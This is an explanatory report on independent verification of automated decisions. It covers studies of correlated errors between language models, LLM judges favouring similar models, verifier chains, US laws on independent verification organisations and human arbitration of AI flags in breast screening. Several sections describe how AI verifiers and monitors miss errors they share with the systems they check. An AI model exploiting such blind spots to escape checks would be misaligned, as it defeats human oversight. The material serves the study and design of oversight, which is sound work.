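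Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

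When both systems are wrong, their answers can be expected to match more often than random picking would predict, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others, including to people. But a comparator misses the error whenever the answers match, whatever the reason. These rates apply only to cases where both systems have failed. On the four-option questions, only about 40 per cent of those joint failures would have appeared as disagreements.

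Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, gave the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. One pair, from the companies Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. A more accurate verifier still leaves fewer cases that both systems get wrong, but in a larger share of those cases the systems may give the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

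Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues measured how similar models are on a scale where zero means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

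Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. But the result is another reason to prefer a verifier that works out its own answer to one that rates the primary system's answer.

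### Choosing a different model family

An office could try to avoid shared errors by buying its verifier from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues, who found average coverage of about 40 per cent, also tested this approach. They used 15 models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their five datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one sentence to another and the tone of film reviews. Pairing the models on each dataset gave 498 combinations.

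With one type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared error rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Part of the reason was that two families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left these two models out, the correlation still fell, but shared error changed by less than one percentage point with the first type of probe and not at all with the second.

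The shared-error formula explains the rest. The models' error rates were high, so about half of their shared errors were chance overlap, which changing the model family doesn't reduce. Chance overlap would make up a smaller share of the errors shared by more accurate systems. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, with error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared errors from 285 to 220 and raise coverage from 43 to 56 per cent. A different family may therefore help a benefit office more than it did in this experiment, if it lowers the correlation by as much.

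Other measurements suggest that choosing models from different families or companies often won't make them independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models and found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

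Asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. When Chen compared three answers from one model with answers from three other models of similar accuracy, the mixed group's vote was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. The correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models.

The pairs of models in Gorbett and colleagues' experiment had shared-error rates from 0.5 to 29 per cent. Because the rates vary so much, testing the actual pair on cases with known answers is much more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

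### Looking for errors among the agreements

Because known answers are often scarce, Gorbett and colleagues count the cases where two systems both accept a claim and its opposite. How many shared errors this test detects depends on how the systems fail. The models' uncorrected answers leaned heavily towards "yes", so the models often accepted both claims, and the test detected 71 to 98 per cent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. After the researchers corrected for this bias, it detected 30 to 78 per cent.

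On three of the datasets, after the same correction, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without an answer key, the test could establish a minimum of 2 to 11 per cent.

The claims must be true opposites. "The claimant earns at least €1,000" and "the claimant earns at most €1,000" are both true of someone who earns exactly €1,000. Two systems that accept both claims would be right, but the test would count this as a shared error.

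Gorbett and colleagues also tried to pick out suspicious agreements. They took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe had come to rejecting each one. In the tenth that came closest to rejection, 23 per cent were shared errors, compared with 10 per cent in a random selection. An office with access to both systems' confidence scores could use such a ranking to find more errors with the same number of reviewers.

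### Why more checkers reach a limit

If one verifier misses too much, an office might add several more. Kohli tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the main test, 100 people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

Kohli's measure, the effective number of votes, is the number of unrelated judges that would give as much information as the panel. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ, it is:

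effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. As more judges are added at the same correlation, this number approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Doubling the panel to 18 judges would raise it to only about 2.4, whereas halving the correlation would raise it to 3.5 with the original nine.

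All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 22 of the 51, the models did not all choose the same wrong label, so a comparator would have reported a disagreement. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label, and these errors made up 9.1 per cent of all unanimous verdicts. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's effective number of votes, to 1.9.

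The task somewhat exaggerates the problem, because people often disagree about these sentences too, and a model can reasonably depart from the majority label. But on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that human panels of about the same size would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting could not show which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

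Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. Unequal accuracy must also have contributed, since the weakest model was right only 57.7 per cent of the time and its vote counted as much as the best model's. The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, which is useful to an office that doesn't know which model is best, but this is a modest gain from using 15 systems.

Chen measured how often every model fails on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. No vote, and no method of picking the best model for each problem, could therefore have scored above 94.8 per cent. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every pair of models underestimated these shared failures, predicting them on only 2.3 per cent of the problems.

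For three systems, error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three fail together. Suppose each system is wrong on two of four cases, and every pair shares exactly one error. All three might fail on the first case, with each failing alone on a different one of the other three. Or each pair might fail together on a different case, so that all three never fail at once. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both arrangements. With only two systems, the error rates and correlation determine exactly how often both fail.

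Chen's limit applies to choosing among the systems' answers. An office that sends disagreements to a person can do better, because systems that are all wrong may still differ, and the person can find an answer that none of them gave. Chen put 79 science questions to the same models with and without multiple-choice options. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from 0 with the options to 10 without them. But wrong written answers are also more likely to differ than wrong multiple-choice answers.

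Another way to combine verifiers is in a chain, where an answer goes out only if every verifier accepts it. Han (2026) works out how correlation affects such a chain in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In the paper's example, half of the original answers are wrong. Each verifier accepts every right answer and, on average, 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

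| Verifiers in the chain | Wrong, if verdicts are unrelated | Wrong, if their correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first verifier removes the errors that are easy to spot. The remaining errors are harder than average, so the second verifier removes a smaller share of them, and the third a smaller share still. Someone who assumed that all five verifiers in a chain would do as well as the first would underestimate the chain's failures by a factor of 20.

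If no verifier of a given kind can detect certain errors, adding more verifiers of that kind cannot reduce the error rate below a minimum. Suppose a chain of them checks 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and 10 of the wrong ones are undetectable. If the verifiers never reject right answers, even an endless chain would accept all 100 right answers and those 10 wrong ones, so about 9 per cent of what it accepts would be wrong. Han also shows that a long chain can do harm when verifiers sometimes reject right answers, because repeated checks may remove unusual but correct answers faster than they remove the remaining errors. Han tested the theory only on simulated data and treated the verifiers as interchangeable, but the minimum error rate follows from simple arithmetic.

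### What makes a checker different

Han advises changing the evidence or the method instead of adding verifiers. The irregular pay example shows how much this could help. Suppose the verifier has a 1 per cent error rate on claims with irregular pay, but a 40 per cent error rate on a different 1,000 claims that the primary system finds easy. Each system still makes 490 errors, so neither has become more accurate. But they now share only about 9 errors, fewer than the 24 expected by chance, and coverage rises from 67 to 98 per cent.

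Using different data can make two systems fail on different cases. The baker's payslip was hard to interpret because it covered five weeks. A verifier that took weekly earnings from the tax authority would avoid that difficulty. It would have others, such as late or missing records, but these would mostly affect other claimants. The benefit is smaller if both sources have the same origin. If the bakery puts the wrong pay on the payslip and also reports it to the tax authority, both systems will produce the same wrong award.

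Using separate specifications can also help, provided that different people write them. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so any misunderstanding of theirs could pass into every program, and the researchers found 21 related faults. Another project compared two independent specifications mathematically before anyone wrote the programs, which exposed mistakes while they were still easy to correct. For a benefit office, this would mean building the verifier from the law itself rather than from the office's rulebook.

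The biggest change of method is to replace judgement with an exact rule. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) compares the two in computer network management. In the system it describes, AI agents change the settings of routers, the devices that direct network traffic. Before the system marks a change as complete, it collects readings from the routers, and a language model judges whether they prove that the change worked.

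One test used six sound dossiers and 24 defective copies, four of each original. Every copy had one visible defect: an outdated reading, output from a command that was not on the approved list, a reading that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw output. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, examined every dossier three times without knowing which were defective. Both accepted every dossier, sound or defective, all three times. A rule-based checker accepted all six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 defective ones.

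The comparison favors the rules, since the researchers wrote the checker for exactly these four kinds of defect. Both models also came from one company, and all the dossiers derived from six network tasks. The models' failure is more informative, because the defects were visible in the text and a second model and repeated readings still did not help detect them. An office that required both models to approve a dossier would have approved every defective one.

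Rules can check things that a reader of the text can't. Another part of the study used 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but which came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A check of the contents alone accepted all 27, while rules that compared each record's source and time with the system's own log rejected them all. A benefit office could similarly confirm that a payslip belongs to the claimant and covers the month in question before any system reads the amount.

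Exact rules catch only defects that someone has foreseen. Zhang and colleagues' checker would have missed a fifth kind of defect, and they say it is not a general way to interpret evidence about a network. A benefit office that has never seen a five-week payslip is unlikely to have a rule for one. Once a caseworker has found the first such error, the office can add a rule that catches every later error of the same kind, but the first has to be found another way, such as through a recalculation from different data or a complaint from the baker.

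## What does an outside verifier need in order to check someone else's decisions?

Even a verifier with its own method and data needs the deployer to send it the inputs, the decision, the version of the rules or model in force, and a time stamp for each case. If any of these is missing, the verifier may raise false alarms or overlook real errors.

### What each record has to contain

Without the inputs, the verifier can test only whether an award is plausible, and the baker's €300 award was plausible but wrong. The inputs should be the original documents rather than the office's reading of them.

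The American court case K.W. v. Armstrong shows how complete such a record can be. The case concerned a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the plaintiffs obtained the training data, the weight of each variable, the constant in the formula, and the inputs and outputs for each participant. With these, an outsider could recalculate any participant's budget. The plaintiffs had to sue to get these records, but a verifier would need them routinely.

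If the decision stays with the office, the office itself has to compare it with the verifier's answer. It could then see that the verifier's €340 conflicts with its own €300 and tell nobody. It is safer to put the comparator outside the office and have the office file its decision there before the verifier's answer arrives.

The rule version matters whenever the rules change. Suppose the government deducts 30 per cent of a claimant's income from the benefit and raises this to 32 per cent on 1 May. A verifier that applies the new rate to the baker's March claim calculates €311, although the office's €328.80 was correct. With a €5 threshold, the comparator would report a disagreement for every March claimant who earned more than about €250. The verifier also needs its own record of which rule applied on which date. If the office is still using the old rate in May by mistake, a verifier that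 adopts the office's version label will use the old rate too.

For a machine-learning model, the label identifies the release that produced the decision. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend against applying a finding about one version to an updated one without a new assessment. According to them, the leading AI companies average about two months between releases, so an unlabelled record soon becomes hard to interpret.

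The time stamp lets the verifier reconstruct what the office could have known. If the bakery corrects its March figure from €904 to €954 in May, a verifier that looks up the baker's pay in June will calculate €314. The office may now have to adjust the award, but its system made no error in March.

None of these items helps with a case the office never sends. An office could hold back decisions it expects to look bad, or lose some through a technical fault. If it numbered all its decisions consecutively, the verifier could notice the gaps.

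### Errors in the deployer's own records

Suppose a clerk types the baker's March pay as €940 instead of €904. The primary system calculates an award of €318, and so does a verifier that receives the typed figure. The comparator reports agreement, and the baker loses €10.80. Better software in the verifier wouldn't catch the error, because €318 is the right award for someone who earns €940.

A verifier can't detect an error that is already in a source it shares with the office. If it reads the payslip itself, it can catch the clerk's typing error but not a mistake by the bakery's payroll department. To catch that mistake, it needs a source that doesn't depend on the bakery, such as the baker's bank statement. If the office lost the application before anyone entered it, the verifier has no decision to check. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment service,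 used five years of real decisions to examine disparities across the whole recruitment process. An audit that broad can find people who dropped out before an algorithm scored them, which a verifier that checks individual cases would miss.

Sometimes the deployer doesn't control its own data. Kalkar and colleagues cite an account of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside contractor, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its system. When state auditors asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which impeded the audits. An office that wants outside verification therefore has to require a data feed in its contract with the software supplier.

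Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result of an assessment, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. The equivalent for a single case is to let the comparator report "not checked" as well as agreement or disagreement. If the comparator counted a case with a missing payslip as an agreement, poor record-keeping would improve the office's results.

Claimants are another source. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and pricing done without the company's consent, describes how people in the UK and the EU can use data protection law to request the data an organisation holds about them. Such requests are a poor substitute for a feed because they cover only people who ask, the answers usually arrive after the decision, and the data still come from the deployer. But the baker would see at once that "€940" was wrong,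 which no recalculation from the same record could show.

### Three ways to connect the systems

The office can hold each decision until the check is complete, let it take effect but keep it reversible, or check a sample afterwards. The table compares these designs using the earlier example of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, in which the primary system makes 500 errors, the verifier makes 1,000, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. It assumes that caseworkers take ten days to settle each disagreement and always decide correctly, and that the sample is one case in 20, checked after three months.

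| | Hold until checked | Proceed, but reversible | Sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files sent outside | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Correct decisions delayed | 754 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions exposed | 254 | 254 | about 13 |
| How long those were in force | not at all | ten days | three months or more |
| Wrong decisions not found | 246 | 246 | about 487 |

Holding disputed decisions prevents the most harm, but it makes people wait ten days for a caseworker, and three-quarters of them had a correct decision from the start. A safe default makes the wait easier when the dispute is about an amount, but is harder to find when the dispute is about whether someone qualifies at all. The office also needs a plan for when the verifier stops responding. It could let decisions take effect after, say, an hour without an answer and queue them for a later check. An outsider should count these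 cases, since an office that found the checks inconvenient would have little reason to repair the connection.

The reversible design delays nobody, and it works well when a later payment can correct the mistake. If the baker receives the missing €40 ten days late, the harm is probably small. Recovering an overpayment is harder, because the claimant may have spent the money and would then owe a debt. An eviction or a deportation may be impossible to reverse. Kalkar and colleagues list the severity and reversibility of harm among the criteria for deciding which AI systems need independent verification, and the office could use the same criteria to sort individual decisions. For example, it could pay new awards immediately but hold refusals and cuts until the check is complete.

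Sampling exposes the fewest people's data but also finds the fewest errors. The verifier should draw the sample itself, since an office that chose the cases could choose easy ones. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that finding problems before a system goes into use is far more effective than finding them afterwards. The claim is plausible, but the paper's success stories don't test it, because they concern systems that were already in use. In one, the Dutch student-grant agency DUO gave outside auditors data and documents, and they found that its algorithm had a discriminatory effect. The paper says that success stories from before deployment are lacking because organisations usually correct such problems before the public hears of them.

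Each file sent outside also creates a privacy risk. The baker's file shows where the baker works and what the job pays, and other files may contain medical details. An office could reduce this risk by replacing names with code numbers, but that would make the verifier less independent, because it couldn't look up the baker's tax record and would again depend on the office's data.

The verifier's software can also run in a controlled environment that limits what can be copied or kept. Kalkar and colleagues recommend such environments for sensitive company information, together with confidentiality agreements and security checks on the evaluators. If the deployer runs the environment, though, it controls the computer used to check its work. A third organisation could run it instead, at extra cost.

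### Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the verifier

An office that chooses its own verifier has a reason to prefer one that rarely disagrees, because each disagreement costs money to review. At €20 a review, the 1,008 disagreements in the example cost about €20,000 to settle. A verifier that wants its contract renewed could loosen its checks, and the drop in disagreements could be mistaken for an improvement.

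Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that understated the risk. The comparison fits a verifier fairly well, although a claimant who receives a wrong decision has more reason to complain than an investor who is still being paid.

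The proposed remedy is to stop companies from choosing their evaluators or paying them directly. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or inadequate qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. For a verifier, the simplest equivalent is a fixed fee per case, whatever the comparator reports.

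Compulsory fees already fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Nobody has tried such a fund for AI evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, a field that would gain from guaranteed funding, though their argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it.

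A verifier also needs a fixed term that the deployer can't cut short, and funding for the whole of that term. Meta's Oversight Board, to which users can appeal against the company's decisions about their posts, gets its money from an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before one ends early, so Meta can't dismiss a member on its own if it dislikes their rulings. But the trust depends on further payments from Meta, so the company could let the money run out.

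Publication needs a similar rule. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the body that supervises evaluators, and to a regulator or court if corrective action is needed. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators assessed, the overall result and its limitations. A verifier could publish how many cases it received each month, how many disagreements there were, and how often the caseworkers ruled for each side, without revealing anything about individual claimants. If the deployer can veto these figures, a poor result may never become public.

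Even a well-funded verifier can become careless. For human evaluators, Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests hidden in ordinary work. A regulator could test verification software the same way, by inserting fictional claims with decisions known to be wrong into the feed and counting how many the software flags. This would directly measure its coverage of those kinds of error.

### Independent verification organisations in US law

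Several US states have begun to regulate outside assessors of AI, and some call them independent verification organisations (IVOs). The assessors examine a system or model, or the controls around it, and do not recheck each decision.

SB 813, one of two laws California passed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. That date is the agency's deadline in the text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the deadline for organisations to obtain the designation. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Companies don't have to use an IVO, and those that do can choose which one, so IVOs still have an incentive to favour their clients to win repeat business.

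The other law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain audits of compliance with state law without registering with the agency, and an auditor can lose its registration for misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that an early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

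Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), applicants propose their own definitions of acceptable risk and the measurements they will use. The state's role is closer to approving these standards than setting them, although Kalkar and colleagues list them as set by the state. IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it. The state can revoke an IVO's approval if a serious weakness in the IVO's methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent.

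Illinois is the only one of these states that requires any company to undergo an assessment. From 2028, the largest developers of the most advanced models must choose and hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. An opinion column in The Korea Times (2026) points out that the law creates no licence for auditors and no board to discipline them, although it bars any auditor that shares a financial interest with the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to have an audit and up to $3 million for later ones. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers from public-records requests.

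Virginia has only requested a study. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked a legislative commission to consider whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and to report by 1 November 2026.

To recheck individual decisions, an IVO would need several things that these laws don't provide: a continuous feed of cases instead of documents gathered for an assessment, a working system that can decide those cases itself, a legal basis for handling claimants' personal data, and funding that grows with the number of cases. Most importantly, a disagreement would need to have some effect, such as suspending the decision or requiring the office to send it to a caseworker. Kalkar and colleagues hold that an IVO's findings should be evidence for others to act on. A disagreement could have the same status, with the caseworker still making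 the decision.

An IVO could be useful sooner by assessing verifiers. Route Fifty's commentary *AI auditing AI* raises the question of who audits the auditor if one AI checks another. An IVO could test a verifier on cases with known answers, measure its coverage and examine its contract for conflicts of interest. This is ordinary system assessment, which IVOs are meant to do anyway.

### How independence wears away

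Two systems that start out independent can unintentionally become alike, most directly through retraining. Suppose the office in the 10,000-decision example gets tired of its 1,008 disagreements and retrains the primary system to give the same answers as the verifier. If this succeeds completely, the disagreements disappear. But the verifier was the less accurate system, so the primary system now makes 1,000 errors instead of 500, and the comparator can't detect any of them.

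Retraining on the caseworkers' rulings is much better, since it teaches the system the right answers. In the best case, the primary system stops making the 254 errors that the verifier caught and still makes the 246 that both systems share. Its error rate falls by about half, but the verifier's coverage falls from 51 per cent to zero, because the verifier can't detect errors that it also makes. All 754 remaining disagreements are false alarms. A manager might then cancel the verifier, thinking its job is done, even though it could still catch new kinds of error after a change in the rules or the payslips.

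Purchasing can have the same effect. The office might buy a document reader built on one company's language model, and a year later the verifier's supplier might switch to the same model, sold under a different brand name. Chen measured correlations of 0.80 for the same model and 0.42 for different ones. At those correlations, two yes-or-no systems that were each wrong 5 per cent of the time would have a coverage of 19 per cent if they shared a model and 55 per cent if they didn't. A contract can require both suppliers to name their underlying models and announce any change, and the office can then repeat its tests on cases with known answers.

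Evaluators can also come to think like the people whose work they check. Kalkar and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that many AI evaluators share social and professional networks, and similar ideas about risk, with AI companies' staff. The Center warns of a "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. If a verifier's engineers learned the benefit rules at the office they now check, they may have learned its misinterpretations too.

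### The case for checking in-house

Many organisations would rather run the second system themselves, for good reasons. Their own staff can see the original files, know the history of odd cases and can ask the clerk who entered a figure. Personal data stay within the organisation, and staff can fix faults without negotiating a contract first. Outside evaluators often work under worse conditions. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that AI developers have restricted evaluators' access to their models and given them very little time. They also accept that a company's internal testing is sometimes enough.

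Speed is a weaker reason to keep verification in-house when the verifier is automated than when it is a team of human evaluators. A recalculation takes about as long inside the office as outside it, and most of the delay comes from the caseworkers, whom the office employs in either case. An in-house verifier doesn't necessarily have better access to data either, because access depends on contracts and legal rights as well as on who employs the checker. Michigan's agency deployed the system but couldn't get reliable data from its contractor, whereas the plaintiffs in K.W. v. Armstrong were outsiders and obtained everything they needed to recalculate a budget.

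Confidentiality is a stronger objection, since every extra copy of a payslip adds some risk that safeguards can reduce but not remove. But an internal team, however good its data, answers to managers who may prefer not to hear about errors.

As a compromise, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to placing independent evaluators inside their organisations with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already put the evaluators' independence at risk. The arrangement may give evaluators the access they need, but the company still sets the terms of their work.

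A benefit office could instead use an internal verifier for every case and an outside one for refusals, cuts and a random sample of the rest. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms, though the survey measured opinion, not errors found. The outside verifier's sample should include cases on which the two internal systems agreed, because those cases include the errors both systems made.

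## What happens when a disagreement goes to a human expert?

The Arguing Machines experiment, like several calculations above, assumed that a person settles every disagreement correctly. Breast screening is the best place to test that assumption, because later diagnoses show who was right. In many European countries, two readers examine each woman's breast X-rays (mammograms) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third person or a panel arbitrates. Researchers have begun to use AI in place of one reader or in addition to both.

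The first reader in these studies is usually a person, whereas a primary system and its verifier are both machines. In both settings, the arbitrator has to settle a conflict between two answers when most alarms are false and at least one answer may come without reasons. However, arbitrators in the studies may side with a human reader against an AI, while a caseworker choosing between two programs has no colleague to side with. Mammograms are also harder to settle than most benefit claims, because a tumour may be too small to show, whereas a caseworker can check the dates on a payslip. The error rates below are therefore not forecasts for a benefit office, though some of the reasons for the errors probably apply there too.

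### Arbitration in London

The largest experiment with real arbitrators used mammograms from two London screening centres. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 women and analysed 45,602. Most of those excluded had images the AI could not process. The human arm used the two readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with that of an AI system made by Google, which employed some of the researchers.

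Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. The images were several years old, so the researchers knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the screening. The original screening had detected some of these cancers, and the next screening, three years later, had detected others. The rest, called interval cancers, had caused symptoms between the two screenings.

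Earlier studies had mostly simulated the arbitration. For example, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma et al., 2023) reused the original arbitrator's decision, or the second reader's if there had been no arbitration. So if the AI flagged a cancer that both readers had missed, the simulation always rejected the AI's flag.

The AI increased the caseload of real arbitrators by 53 per cent across both centres, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the first centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, the caseload rose from 891 to 2,158. The second centre also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, so its caseload was higher to begin with, and it rose from 2,558 to 3,125.

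The AI still saved time overall, because it replaced 45,602 readings and added only 1,834 arbitrations. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, the saving calculated from these counts is about a third, somewhat less than the 40 per cent they report. However, first readers and arbitrators are not always the same people, so a centre can save time overall and still run short of arbitrators.

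The table shows what arbitration did to the results. "Before" treats a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers from the original screening, recalled | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers, recalled | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-screening cancers, recalled | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
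| Women without cancer, not recalled (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100 per cent was guaranteed, because a cancer could only count as found at the original screening if a reader had flagged it then. After arbitration, the AI arm had recalled 49.2 per cent of all the women with cancer and the human arm 48.0 per cent, so the AI was an adequate substitute for the second reader. But before arbitration the AI had flagged far more of the cancers that people had missed, and arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage.

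### Why arbitrators discarded true warnings

In the AI arm, arbitration reduced the number of women recalled without cancer from about 5,300 to about 1,440. It also dismissed about 117 women with cancer whom at least one reader had flagged, or one for roughly every 33 false alarms it removed.

Comparing the arbitrators' decisions with the AI's alone shows the same trade-off. The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it flagged a woman without cancer, but they also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer. Only 13 of those cancers were found at the original screening, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening.

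Both results come from the same judgement. An arbitrator asks whether the images show enough to justify a recall. Most false alarms fail that test, but so does a cancer so faint that the original readers passed the image as normal, because it looks much the same to the arbitrator as it did to them. The arbitrators' errors therefore correlate with the first reader's. People made the final decision even in the cases that people find hard to see, where the AI had most to add.

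The arbitrators also knew that most alarms are false. Of the 8,732 cases they reviewed, 8,148 (93 per cent) involved no cancer. The AI gave them little help in finding the cancers, because it drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no score or reason.

The boxes were sometimes misleading. The researchers knew the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so arbitrators who saw nothing alarming inside the box were right about that area. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 cases, the cancer along with other areas in 20, and one of several cancers in the remaining four.

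The AI's 32.4 per cent therefore overstates how many cancers the arbitrators could have caught. On its own, the AI flagged 27 per cent of the women with interval cancers but marked the right spot in only 16 per cent. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram.

Earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse, were another reason for dismissing alarms. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, and in about two-thirds of those cases the arbitrators said the older images had affected their decision. An arbitrator who sees the same shadow in an image from three years ago has good reason to think it harmless, but will sometimes be wrong.

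### How often the expert has to be right

A smaller experiment at a hospital in Strasbourg shows how often a person who makes the final decision is wrong. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision, without separate arbitration. This produced 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately.

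The second reader, who had the final say, disagreed with the first in 281 of them and was right in 213, or about three-quarters. In those 213, the second reader removed 193 false alarms and found 20 missed cancers. In the other 68, the second reader was wrong, adding 55 false alarms and dismissing 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

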